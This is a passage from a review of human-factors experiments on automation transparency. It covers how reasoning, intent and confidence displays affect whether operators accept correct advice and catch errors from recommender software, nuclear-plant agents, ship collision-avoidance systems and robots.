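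When students had a recommendation, those who also had charts chose the right vehicle on 91 percent of missions, significantly more often than those without charts. Without a recommendation, students with charts were right on 86 percent of missions, which was not significantly more often than students without charts. Gegoff and colleagues had expected the charts to help most when students had no recommendation.

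The charts' benefit with advice did not differ significantly from their benefit without it (p = 0.28), so the experiment does not establish that information needs a recommendation to be useful. It also gives no support to the idea that information works better alone.

Students examined the charts slightly more carefully when they had to decide unaided. They judged the charts' accuracy correctly on 94 percent of missions without a recommendation and 93 percent with one. That difference is statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice. Recommendations raised students' overall accuracy from 85 to 89 percent and made correct decisions about a second faster.

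The students with detailed charts were no better than those with simple charts at judging the charts' accuracy or choosing a vehicle, even though the detailed charts gave them a way to spot errors. If the software had missed a traffic jam, the jam's symbol was absent from the detailed chart, and a student could notice this by comparing the chart with the map. A student with the simple chart saw only an incorrect score.

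Students with detailed charts made correct decisions faster than those with simple charts (15.7 seconds compared with 19.9) and rated their workload lower (53 out of 100 compared with 59). A display that shows how the system reached its answer can be easier to check than one that shows only the answer, even though it contains more information. Students with no charts were still the fastest, at 14.2 seconds.

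The experiment also shows how loosely researchers apply the SAT levels. Gegoff and colleagues class the detailed charts as broadly level 3 because the charts show how the software projected the effects of traffic and other factors. But much of the added detail was the arithmetic behind a score, which could just as well count as reasoning, and so as level 2.

When shown with recommendations, the charts raised students' sensitivity but also made them more inclined to agree. The students learned after every mission whether the advice had been correct, so they had far more warning of errors than an operator facing a first failure.

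Gegoff and colleagues count information as transparency only when it accompanies advice from automation and helps people understand that advice. This definition suits automation that recommends an action and waits for the operator's response. But much automation acts without the operator's approval, and Gegoff and colleagues suggest that its operators may need other displays, such as one that tracks its activity in real time or makes a change of mode obvious.

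### Three experiments in a nuclear control room

Nuclear plants use small automatic devices and, at least in experiments, software that runs much of the plant. Skraaning and Jamieson tested transparency for both kinds of automation in three experiments with licensed operating crews. The experiments took place in full-scope simulators, which reproduce a plant's control room and behaviour.

Two of the experiments concerned automation of individual components. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list the main types. Interlocks block unsafe actions. Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure. Limitations and protections keep those quantities within set bounds. Programs switch groups of components on or off in sequence. All of these can act without the crew noticing. An operator who tries to start a pump and gets no response may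 not realise that an interlock is blocking it.

The review gives the fullest description of what the crews saw. The transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the component involved, and separate displays gave details of the controllers and programs. Some crews also heard spoken messages about the automation. With this information, crews responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations in the plant, achieved more of their goals and found the work less demanding.

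Their self-rated awareness improved only in the second experiment, when the spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as which equipment it was. In the first experiment, performance improved with displays that reported failures without causes, but awareness did not. This is another reason to doubt that transparency helps only by raising awareness.

In the third experiment, an agent carried out the procedures for starting the reactor from cold and bringing it to half power. The crew monitored the plant and stepped in when the agent ran into trouble. Without transparency, they had to work out what the agent was doing from the plant's readings. With it, they had two additional displays that showed the agent's current step, its alerts, its upcoming actions and a record of its past actions.

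The extra displays did not improve awareness, workload or task success. Crews who had them detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked plant information less often. The agent's displays met almost any definition of transparency, but they made operators worse at the monitoring needed to catch a failure.

Skraaning and Jamieson therefore warn designers not to assume that what works for components will work for agents. A component's status appears next to equipment the operator is already watching. An agent that runs the whole plant produces its own stream of activity, which the operator must follow along with the plant. The review suggests that the crews may not have had the capacity to monitor both, and that the separate displays drew their attention away. Skraaning and colleagues also cite this experiment as evidence that showing operators the automation's workings can overload them.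 They propose looking for a "translucent" design, which would give operators a simplified rationale instead of a full account, but they know of no established method for producing one.

The warning is reasonable, but the agent may not have been the cause. The information differed in where it was displayed as well as in the kind of automation it described. The operators had never worked with automation that took control of the whole plant, and the study also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the study's data for moments when the crews had lost touch with the plant. They identified 17 probable cases for experts to examine, and concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. If the crews were already keeping up, the displays could do little to restore awareness but could still take up attention.

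Agent displays have helped in other settings. The mule's display improved users' awareness without adding to their workload, although they never had to correct the mule. In the experiments on advisers for uncrewed vehicles, people with more transparent displays often accepted more of the agent's correct proposals and rejected more of its wrong ones. But those agents waited for a decision and displayed information about it, whereas the reactor crews had to monitor an agent that was already acting.

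Two studies in the review offer a closer comparison. In both, people monitored uncrewed aircraft, steered them away from hazards by hand and also searched for targets. When the aircraft displayed their flight paths and capabilities, people had better awareness and lower workload, and there was some evidence that they began evasive manoeuvres sooner. Transparency can therefore help people even when an agent acts largely on its own.

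This weakens the case for treating agents as a special problem, but it does not refute the nuclear result, because a few aircraft are much simpler to monitor than a reactor and most of the studies in the review used students or other people without professional experience. Designers also need to know whether the location of the information mattered. An experiment could test this by showing the agent's current step to some crews on a separate screen and to others beside the pumps and valves the agent was operating.

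## Showing the reasoning behind automated advice

The vehicle task that Gegoff and colleagues used to separate information from advice belongs to a longer series of experiments, many from the University of Western Australia. These experiments test whether people judge advice better when they can see how the software reached it. The software only advises, and nothing happens until the participant decides. A useful display should therefore help people reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more good advice.

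### How the vehicle task works

For each mission, a map shows two available uninhabited vehicles, which may travel by air, land or water. Each vehicle has scores for time to destination, discoverability and fuel use, and lower is better on all three. Each of these capabilities has a percentage weight that changes from mission to mission. The better vehicle has the lower scores on the capabilities that together carry most of the weight.

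Environmental factors such as rain can change the scores. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a version in which the map shows four of these factors as yellow symbols. A letter beside each symbol shows which capability the factor affects, and a number shows how much to add or subtract. A factor counts only if its symbol lies on a vehicle's route.

Software called the Recommender makes its own calculation and lists the vehicle it favours as Plan A and the other as Plan B. The participant has 25 seconds to choose, then learns whether the advice and the choice were right.

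Take an invented mission in which a storm on vehicle 1's route adds ten minutes to its journey.

| Capability | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Better vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to destination | 45% | 20 minutes, or 30 with the storm | 26 minutes | Vehicle 2, but vehicle 1 if the storm is left out |
| Discoverability | 45% | 30 | 24 | Vehicle 2 |
| Fuel | 10% | 15 | 18 | Vehicle 1 |

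Vehicle 2 is the right choice because it is better on time and discoverability, which together carry 90 percent of the weight. If the Recommender leaves out the storm, vehicle 1 seems better on time and fuel, which together carry 55 percent, and becomes Plan A.

In the low-transparency version, participants see this recommendation and a table in which larger rows mark more important capabilities. To catch the mistake, they have to notice the storm on the map, add ten minutes to vehicle 1's time and compare the result with vehicle 2's.

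The high-transparency version adds a bar chart for each capability, showing the scores that the Recommender calculated. The symbols of any factors it used appear above each bar, with the amounts it added or subtracted. A green border marks the vehicle it rated better on that capability, and the table labels the two vehicles "better" and "poorer".

In the invented mission, vehicle 1's time bar would show 20 minutes with no storm symbol above it, while the map showed a storm on the route. That mismatch reveals the omission. A miscalculation is harder to spot, because the symbol is there but the number beside it is wrong. The chart might add four minutes where the map shows ten.

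The advice can be right even if the operator finds an error in the reasoning behind it. If the storm added only four minutes, vehicle 1 would still arrive first, and Plan A would be right even though the Recommender had ignored the storm. The experimenters put harmless errors like this into a tenth of the missions with correct advice.

Both versions of the display contain everything a participant needs to work out the right answer, and the bar charts add only the Recommender's working. Trapsilawati's vertical display, by contrast, gave controllers a view of the traffic that they had previously lacked. The bar charts are therefore a purer test of whether seeing a machine's reasoning helps.

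### More good advice accepted, but no more errors caught

In the 2024 experiment reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students completed 100 missions with each version. The Recommender was right on 75 of every 100 missions. About half also saw a statement of the Recommender's confidence, which made no overall difference. The table gives the results for the 64 students who did not see this statement.

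| Per 100 missions | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted, out of 75 | 64 | 68 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 25 | 18 | 18 |
| Right choices in total | 82 | 86 |

When people were shown the reasoning, they rejected about four fewer good recommendations. They still accepted about seven wrong ones, even though the charts contained the evidence against those recommendations.

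The advice itself did little to help these students. On 20 practice missions without the Recommender, they chose correctly 84 percent of the time, slightly more often than they later did with advice and the low-transparency display. The comparison is rough because the practice missions were few and came first.

Average sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.79 to 2.18 when people could see the reasoning, and response bias (c) moved from −0.23 to −0.40, towards agreement. Both changes lead people to accept more correct advice, but better sensitivity helps them reject wrong advice, while a stronger tendency to agree leads them to accept it.

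We can estimate the size of each effect from the group's average hit and correct rejection rates. If sensitivity had improved by the same amount but bias had not changed, people would have accepted about 66 of the 75 correct recommendations and rejected about 19 of the 25 wrong ones. The greater tendency to agree therefore led them to accept about two more correct recommendations and about one more wrong one.

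That trade-off is sensible if every mistake does the same harm. When most advice is right, people do best by agreeing with the software in doubtful cases. In the signal detection model, the bias that produces the most correct choices is the natural logarithm of the odds that advice is wrong, divided by d′. The group's average rates give a d′ of 1.95, so the best bias is ln(25/75) ÷ 1.95, or −0.56. These students could have made slightly more correct choices by agreeing even more readily, but they would have caught fewer errors. That would be a poor trade-off where one wrong recommendation could cause a collision.

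In earlier experiments, Mercado and colleagues (2016) and Stowers and colleagues (2020) also asked people to choose between a recommended plan and an alternative for uninhabited vehicles. People used the advice more accurately when they saw more of the reasoning and predictions behind it, and they took no longer and reported no more workload. Some displays also warned of uncertainty in the environment, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed the first five studies of this kind and found that displaying an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but the results for trust and ease of use were inconsistent.

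In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, by contrast, people with a more transparent display rejected wrong advice less often and were worse at telling it from correct advice.

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) averaged the differences between higher and lower transparency across six of their own experiments on the vehicle task, giving more weight to the more precise results. Higher transparency improved sensitivity, entirely because people accepted more correct advice. They did not reject significantly more wrong advice, and their general tendency to agree increased. They also made correct decisions faster and reported lower workload.

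The pooled result is better evidence than any single experiment, but it may be too favourable. All four older experiments in the pool found better sensitivity, so the pool cannot include the 2021 experiment that found the reverse.

The two new experiments in the pool gave weaker results. They had 73 and 88 students and used a Recommender that was right 80 percent of the time. Neither found a significant overall difference in sensitivity. In the experiment with 73 students, higher transparency raised the hit rate from 88 to 92 percent and moved bias from −0.30 to −0.48. Correct rejections were lowest with the more transparent display, although that difference could easily be due to chance. This experiment mixed the two displays at random from one mission to the next, which may have kept people from settling into a way of using either.

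In the experiment with 88 students, each display had its own block of 50 missions. In the first block, students with the more transparent display did no better than those with the less transparent one. In the last block, those with the more transparent display had better sensitivity and decided faster. People may need a lot of practice before the charts help them. If so, an operator who looks at the reasoning only occasionally might gain nothing from it.

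The benefit does not always extend to other tasks. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* tested people on a task in which the situation kept changing while they decided, and transparency had no significant effect on any measure of performance. The vehicle task is easier in this respect because the storm does not move while the participant reads the chart.

Most participants in the vehicle task were students, but their inexperience probably doesn't explain the benefits of transparency. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites studies in which experts in realistic simulators generally performed better with transparency. But many of those experts were supervising automation as it worked, so the studies don't show whether experts would catch more of the Recommender's mistakes.

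### When the software is usually right

People tend to reject too much good advice from an unreliable aid and accept too much bad advice from a reliable one. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested whether seeing the aid's reasoning corrects both tendencies.

They divided 193 people into four groups. The Recommender was either 65 or 90 percent reliable, and participants saw either simple charts with the final scores or detailed charts that also showed how the software had calculated them. Participants knew only that the software was "reasonably" or "highly" reliable. On each of 120 missions, they chose a plan and judged whether the Recommender's information was accurate.

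With the simple charts, the hit rate was much lower for the less reliable software than for the more reliable software, but with the detailed charts the two hit rates did not differ significantly. Gegoff and colleagues concluded that transparency had removed the extra disuse that unreliable automation causes.

The definition of a hit complicates this conclusion. A hit required the participant to accept the correct plan and to judge the information correctly. Someone who chose Plan A but wrongly thought the charts were accurate counted as a miss, even without having rejected good advice. The detailed charts may have helped people understand the advice as well as accept it, and the published hit rate combines the two. The same pattern appeared in the 90 missions that were identical at both levels of reliability, so differences between the missions do not explain it.

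The detailed charts did not prevent misuse. People who had them rejected 76 percent of the wrong advice from the less reliable software but only 65 percent from the more reliable software. People with simple charts rejected 67 percent of the wrong advice from the more reliable software, so knowing how the software calculated its scores did not help people catch its errors when it was usually right.

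The drop from 76 to 65 percent is less certain than it looks. It was significant in a planned comparison, but the broader test of whether transparency changes the effect of reliability was not significant (p = 0.12). The more reliable software also made errors on only 12 of the 120 missions, including any harmless ones, so each person's score depended on very few pieces of wrong advice.

Even so, 12 errors in 120 missions is a far higher error rate than operators meet in most safety-critical work. Across the Western Australian experiments with known reliability, the software made errors on between 10 and 35 percent of missions. The training warned participants to expect mistakes, and feedback after each mission reminded them. None of these experiments tests how operators respond to a first failure. If reasoning displays do less to expose errors as errors become rarer, they may do least for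 an operator who has never seen one, but these data don't measure the size of that effect.

### Do people skip the check, or does the display persuade them?

The charts contain the evidence needed to reject wrong advice, yet, oddly, they do not lead people to reject more of it. Many of the researchers suspect that people do not examine the charts closely enough. This fits the model of visual attention that Wickens uses, in which people check less when they expect to find less. Gegoff and colleagues point out that people made correct decisions fastest when they had both the detailed charts and the more reliable software, which is consistent with less checking. But people would also decide faster if the detailed charts were easier to use, and the experiment did not record where they looked.

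*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) measured checking more directly, by letting participants verify the advice with a calculator at the cost of part of their payment. With higher transparency, participants used the calculator less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. They seem to have treated the explanation as a substitute for verification. That is reasonable when the explanation is sound, but an explanation can contain the same mistake as the advice.

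The experiment also varied how much money a wrong decision would cost. When more was at stake, people used the calculator more and rejected more of the wrong advice, which suggests that extra effort can catch errors. However, Tatasciore and colleagues used the same kind of payment scheme in their experiment with 73 students, and higher stakes did not help the students reject wrong advice.

Other results suggest that people don't simply ignore the charts. In the experiment that separated information from advice, Gegoff and colleagues asked some students whether the charts were accurate, and those students were right on more than nine missions in ten. Roughly a third of the missions contained an error, so always answering "accurate" would have been right only about two-thirds of the time. These students were clearly checking the charts, although the question gave them a reason to.

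Asking people to check does not seem to be enough either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants received a message whenever their trust in the software was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and examine the display carefully. The messages did not make their decisions more accurate. Higher transparency did, but the messages did not add to its benefit. Perhaps people ignored the instruction, or looked harder and still failed to see what was wrong.

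This kind of display might also make bad advice more convincing. When the Recommender omits the storm, the chart shows a short bar with a green border for vehicle 1, and the table labels the vehicle "better". The participant sees the wrong conclusion several times, while the only evidence against it is a missing symbol. The 2021 experiment, in which people became worse at telling good advice from bad, is consistent with this effect.

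Persuasion cannot fully explain the greater tendency to agree with the advice, because people in the 2024 experiment did not accept more wrong advice when they saw the reasoning. Their trust ratings rose from 2.29 to 2.58 on a five-point scale, but in the reliability experiment trust did not change with transparency. People may have agreed more partly because they correctly judged that most of the advice was sound.

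The charts may also make it easier to confirm good advice than to overturn bad advice. Participants can accept Plan A at once if every symbol and number on the chart matches the map. If something doesn't match, they have to correct the score, check whether the better vehicle changes and compare the weights again, all within 25 seconds. Some errors are harmless, which gives people a reason to ignore a discrepancy. This would explain why hits improved but correct rejections did not, even among people who looked carefully.

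Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If people do not look, designers need to put the map's information and the charts together so that a mismatch stands out. If people accept the advice because of how it is displayed, removing the green borders and the "better" labels might help. If people struggle to work out what an error changes, they need a way to correct the score and see the recommendation update. Gegoff and colleagues recommend tracking people's eye movements, or covering parts of the display until people choose to reveal them. Either method would distinguish people who never looked at the faulty bar from those who looked and accepted the advice anyway.

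### How much reasoning to show

Wright and colleagues found that showing more reasoning is not always better. In their experiments, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes to a person guiding a convoy of vehicles. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the reason for it, such as a possible threat on the road ahead. Still others saw the suggestion, the reason, and the age of the information behind the suggestion.

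Participants performed better when they saw the reasons for RoboLeader's advice. According to Bhaskara, however, adding more information sometimes made performance worse, possibly because too much information overwhelms the operator. But overwhelmed operators would normally rate their workload higher or take longer to respond, and participants who received more information did neither.

Ambiguity may be the better explanation. A person who learns that a warning is several hours old has to decide, without help from the display, whether the threat is still there. Deferring to RoboLeader is easier, particularly if it seems to have already accounted for the warning's age.

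The vehicle experiments support this reading. In the reliability experiment, as in the one that separated information from advice, people made correct decisions faster with the detailed charts than with the simple ones (13.5 seconds against 18.0). The detailed charts added symbols and numbers that people could compare directly with the map. A participant who sees "+4" on the chart and "+10" on the map knows that the software has made a mistake, but someone shown the age of a warning has nothing to compare it with.

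## Showing what the automation intends to do next

An operator can also judge a plan by its predicted result, without examining the reasoning behind it. An intent display shows the automation's next action and, usually, the predicted result. For example, a line on a map can mark a vehicle's planned route, with its expected arrival time. In the three-level model of transparency, the planned action belongs to level 1 and the predicted result to level 3.

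An explanation can give only true reasons for an action that is still wrong. When the Recommender in the vehicle task overlooked a storm, the only clue in its charts was a missing symbol. An intent display can turn this sort of omission into a visible conflict, such as a planned route that runs through an obstacle. An operator who can see both the route and the obstacle doesn't need to know why the software overlooked the obstacle.

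Intent displays can also reveal when the automation fails to carry out its plan. If the screen shows a right turn and the vehicle goes left, the operator knows something is wrong. Without the displayed plan, the left turn might look deliberate.

To catch a bad plan, the operator needs enough time to stop it and an understanding of the situation that doesn't depend on the automation's data.

### A turn that overlooks a small boat

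Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, designed a display for people supervising a ship that avoids collisions automatically. The supervisor might work in a control centre on shore. A radar screen shows the ship at the centre and a line marking its planned track over the next 18 minutes, in six-minute steps. The letters "GW" mean that the planned action is to give way.

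In their illustration, the ship is approaching another vessel head-on and is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard (right). Suppose the ship is travelling at 12 knots and will turn in six minutes, and the system has ignored a small fishing boat stopped ahead and to the right. On its present course, the ship would pass half a nautical mile from the boat, but after the turn it would head straight for the boat.

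Without the planned track on the screen, nothing looks wrong for the first six minutes. Then the ship turns, leaving the supervisor 12 minutes to notice the new heading and decide whether to intervene. The supervisor might reasonably assume that the ship will turn again before it reaches the boat.

With the planned track displayed, the supervisor can see 18 minutes ahead that it ends at the boat. The ship is still on a safe course then, so there is time to order a different turn. An explanation alone would probably reassure the supervisor, because the ship is turning to give way to the oncoming vessel.

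Fuller versions of the display could help with diagnosis. One version marks the vessel on a collision course in red and another vessel that matters to the manoeuvre in orange. The fullest version also puts a green circle around every vessel the system has detected. A green circle around the fishing boat without any red or orange marking would suggest that the system had detected the boat but classed it as unimportant, while a missing circle would suggest that it had not detected the boat.

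All this depends on the boat appearing on the screen. If the radar has missed it, the planned track appears to cross empty water. A navigator on the bridge might still see the boat through the window, but a supervisor on shore would need a camera or another separate source of information.

### What the navigators understood

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 nautical navigators interpreted the output of an autonomous collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. The display's four transparency levels differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

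The situations were either simple or complex. In the team's preparatory work, a simple situation was one where the ship could turn in any direction, while a complex one had an obstacle, such as a buoy, that ruled out some turns.

More transparency improved the navigators' awareness and did not increase their workload. Complex traffic generally lowered awareness, increased workload and slowed comprehension, whatever the level of transparency. But transparency protected the navigators' understanding of the system's reasoning from the effect of complex traffic.

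Navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning, but in the vehicle task, detailed charts sped up correct decisions. A short delay would hardly matter with 18 minutes to spare, but van de Merwe and colleagues warn designers to be careful in time-critical work.

The results are probably better evidence about adding information to a plan than about showing the plan itself. The preparatory work treated the system's decision and planned track as the minimum a supervisor needs, and added reasoning and input data.

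The experiment also does not directly show whether navigators would catch a bad manoeuvre. The preparatory work left technical failures out of the traffic situations, and the reported results cover awareness, workload and comprehension time, but not whether navigators detected errors. In a workshop to refine the display, the team asked navigators how they thought the system would solve each conflict, not how they would solve it themselves. A navigator could correctly predict a turn without noticing that it would hit a fishing boat.

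Researchers can measure detection by asking people to judge plans that are sometimes bad. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017), 32 people judged whether each of 14 planned robot-arm motions would hit blocks on a table. They did this with no display of the motion, with a flat display and with a headset. The experimenters recorded both the collisions people missed and the safe motions they wrongly rejected. Participants could walk around the table, so they had their own view of the blocks. A similar test for navigators would mix safe manoeuvres with dangerous ones and ask which to stop.

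### A robot that shows its expected results

The robotic mule described earlier comes from a US military research project called the Autonomous Squad Member. In an early experiment reported in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) compared displays of status, reasoning and projections. They divided 45 students into three groups, and each group monitored a simulated robot on a route past hazards.

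The first group saw icons for the current state of four resources, including the battery and communications. The second group also saw coloured zones marking conditions that could affect the robot, such as difficult terrain or enemy shelling. The third group saw all of this plus an indication of how certain each zone was and a second set of icons that predicted the robot's resources at the end of the route.

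The three groups averaged 78, 78 and 76 percent on the questions used to compare them. The groups differed on a combined statistical test, but follow-up comparisons did not show which ones. Workload did not differ between the groups. When Boyce and colleagues asked the third group which parts of the display were useful, 12 of the 15 students named the current-status icons and nobody named the predicted ones.

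This is weak evidence against projections, because the students had little need for them. None of the eight questions was about what would happen next. They covered, for example, which resources were green at the time, what hazard the robot had last passed and why its resources had fallen. The groups were also small, and Boyce and colleagues suggest treating the experiment as a pilot. It did not include a robot failure or measure whether anyone could detect one.

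Later experiments tested projections more fairly. *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) found that people were most aware of the robot, and trusted it most, when the display showed predicted outcomes as well as the robot's planned actions and reasons. *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) reported much the same result from the four-display experiment described earlier, which had 60 participants.

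Even the most basic transparency level in these experiments showed the robot's planned actions, so the gain from projections came from adding the expected result. Some of that gain may have been built into the test, since a display of the robot's predicted power use makes a question about its future power easier to answer. Neither experiment tested whether people who knew the robot's predictions could also catch its mistakes.

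The experiment in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020) did include robot errors. Participants looked for targets in the environment while watching a simulated squad of soldiers and a robot cross a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly, but the robot sometimes misinterpreted events and did the wrong thing.

The robot's transparency made no difference to workload, awareness or the number of targets people found. But the experiment did not test the value of showing intent, because the robot always showed it. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), the robot always reported its actions, the reasons for them and the expected outcome. The more transparent version added only the logic behind its decisions.

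Participants evidently noticed some of the mistakes, since they rated the robot as less reliable afterwards, even when it made no further errors. They also became less confident in their own ratings. These ratings do not show whether anyone anticipated a mistake in time to prevent it. Neither does the target-detection score, because the targets were objects in the environment, not the robot's errors. The soldiers' correct behaviour may have made the robot's mistakes unusually easy to spot.

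Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency for human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, say that people's performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent. Their evidence comes from the squad project and a second project in which an agent helped people plan missions for several uncrewed vehicles. Only the planning experiments can support the claim that transparency helps people catch failures, because they let people reject the agent's proposals, which was not part of people's job in the squad experiments.

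### Acting on a short warning

A driver may have only a second or two to respond to what a car is about to do. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) had 64 students drive a simulated car that braked automatically for hazards such as jaywalkers. About a second before the car braked, some drivers heard "Car is braking", some heard "Obstacle ahead", some heard a message combining the two, and the rest heard nothing.

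Drivers who heard only that the car was braking ran over the edge of the road most often, an average of 2.81 times on the 12-kilometre course. Those who heard the combined message did so 1.06 times, the fewest of any group, although they felt the most negative about the experience. "Obstacle ahead" on its own made no difference compared with no message. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering, which was still their job.

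That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Each group had only 16 drivers, and five of the six driving measures, including collisions and speeding, showed no significant effect. The experiment did not test a failure of the automatic braking or measure whether drivers would notice one.

"Car is braking" is also a poor example of an intent display, because it gives drivers nothing to compare with the road, and one second is hardly enough time to judge whether the car should brake. "Obstacle ahead" gives a reason rather than an intended action, but drivers can check it by looking up. Whether drivers can check a message may matter more for catching mistakes than whether it describes an action or a reason.

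People working beside a robot can more easily check its plans. In *Mixed Reality as Communication Medium for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), participants shared a table with a robot called Baxter. When a headset showed them its intentions in advance, they collided with it less often, and at least half of them finished without a collision. They did not complete the task significantly faster.

They were also more likely to help Baxter by slightly moving a tool or piece of wood that was badly placed for it to grasp. This is some evidence that people can use a displayed plan to prevent a failure, although a misplaced tool is a simple problem and they could see the table for themselves.

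## Showing how confident the automation is in each case

A display of the automation's reasoning or intent helps only operators who look at it, and people look less carefully when the automation is usually right. Researchers have therefore tried adding confidence displays to show operators when a closer look is worthwhile. These displays show how likely the automation is to be right in each case, using a percentage, a colour or a phrase such as "highly confident".

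### Confidence, reliability and calibration

*Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012) gives the example of satellite navigation. A device could base its confidence on how many satellites it has locked on to, how strong their signals are and how old its maps are. With few satellites, weak signals and old maps, it would show low confidence in its directions.

Overall reliability is the share of cases the automation gets right in the long run. A driver who knows only that a navigation device is right 95 percent of the time has no reason to doubt one turn more than another, whereas a confidence figure can change at every junction.

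Confidence in the advice also differs from uncertainty about the environment. A confidence figure applies to the advice itself, but a warning that fog might slow a vehicle covers only one input, so the operator still has to work out whether the fog matters to the choice of vehicle. If one vehicle is far better than the other, the advice may be sound however thick the fog is.

Confidence figures are calibrated if they match the results, so that nine in ten of the recommendations marked "90 percent" are right. To be useful, the figures must also be lower, on the whole, for wrong advice than for correct advice. An aid that is right in three-quarters of cases could mark every recommendation "75 percent" and be perfectly calibrated, but the operator would learn nothing beyond its overall reliability.

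The argument for these displays rests on Wickens's model of attention, in which operators check more when they expect to find something. Low confidence should therefore prompt the operator to check the map or the instruments, while high confidence lets the operator accept the advice and spend the time on something else.

### Pilots who rejected doubtful advice

The most encouraging evidence comes from pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, which can cause a stall. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches, some with an automated aid that gave advice about icing and some without. Accurate information from the aid helped, but inaccurate information made pilots perform worse than those who had no aid.

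In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested whether a confidence display would help pilots use a decision aid. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability (70 percent, according to Price). The others also saw a graph of its confidence on the current approach and the previous four.

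Pilots with the graph had significantly fewer stalls and judged the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if that response did not work. This matters for recovery because a pilot who has followed a wrong diagnosis must abandon it before trying something else. According to Price, pilots without the graph made twice as many errors on the main task.

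However, the graph did not always lead pilots to examine the advice. Many reported simply rejecting all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that the aid was right on 89 percent of high-confidence trials but only 25 percent of low-confidence ones. With two options to choose from, a pilot who always did the opposite of low-confidence advice would be right three times in four without checking it. This strategy works only if low-confidence advice is wrong more often than not.

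The pilots also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which happened once per session. Everyone in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the graph did not use up extra attention. Price points out that an event everyone missed cannot show whether one group had less attention to spare. Still, confidence information about one system did not help the pilots notice a failure in another.

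### Alarms with more than one level

Alarms raise a similar problem. Missing a dangerous event usually does more harm than a false alarm, so designers make alarms very sensitive, and many of their alerts are false. People then respond slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry wolf effect. A likelihood alarm shows how probable the danger is, for instance with a yellow warning for a possible fault and a red alarm for a probable one.

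*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) describes an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey in a simulated chemical plant. Participants decided whether to repair containers that an alarm had flagged as faulty, while also working out orders for chemicals. With an ordinary alarm, 43 percent of alerts were true, and people who had no way to check responded to about 70 percent of the alerts. The likelihood alarm flagged as many containers but split them into red alarms, 88 percent of which were true, and warnings, 29 percent of which were true. People responded to 99 percent of the red alarms and 31 percent of the warnings.

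Other participants in that experiment could inspect a container before deciding. Those with the likelihood alarm inspected 92 percent of the containers that triggered a warning but only 37 percent of those that triggered a red alarm. Those with the ordinary alarm inspected nearly everything. The attention argument predicts this pattern. But people who could inspect containers made about equally few mistakes with either alarm. Those with the likelihood alarm were simply faster and completed more orders.

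Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk then tested 44 students who could not inspect the containers. They compared an ordinary alarm with two likelihood alarms, one with two levels of alert and one with three. Both likelihood alarms led to fewer unnecessary repairs, but neither significantly reduced the number of faulty containers that people left unrepaired, the more dangerous mistake. This time, neither improved performance on the orders.

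The dangerous mistakes probably persisted because people with two levels of alert ignored most of the weaker warnings, some of which were true. Each system raised 68 alerts per 100 containers. People with the ordinary alarm ignored 30 of them. If 43 percent of those were true, they left about 13 faulty containers unrepaired. People with two levels of alert responded to every red alarm but ignored 40 of the 52 warnings. If 29 percent of those were true, they left about 12 faulty containers unrepaired.

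### Ratings that people did not use

Even an informative confidence rating may have no effect. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017), participants judged whether random-dot images were mostly blue or mostly orange. They were right about 84 percent of the time on their own, and an aid that gave its answer before they saw each image was right 93 percent of the time. In two of the three experiments, the aid's answer included a number, as in "Orange 2.14", and participants knew that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be correct.

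The aid raised participants' sensitivity (d′) by 0.48 and 0.58 when it gave a number, and by 0.55 when it gave only a colour. With or without the number, people using the aid were right about 90 percent of the time. The aid alone was right more often, so they would have done better to accept every verdict.

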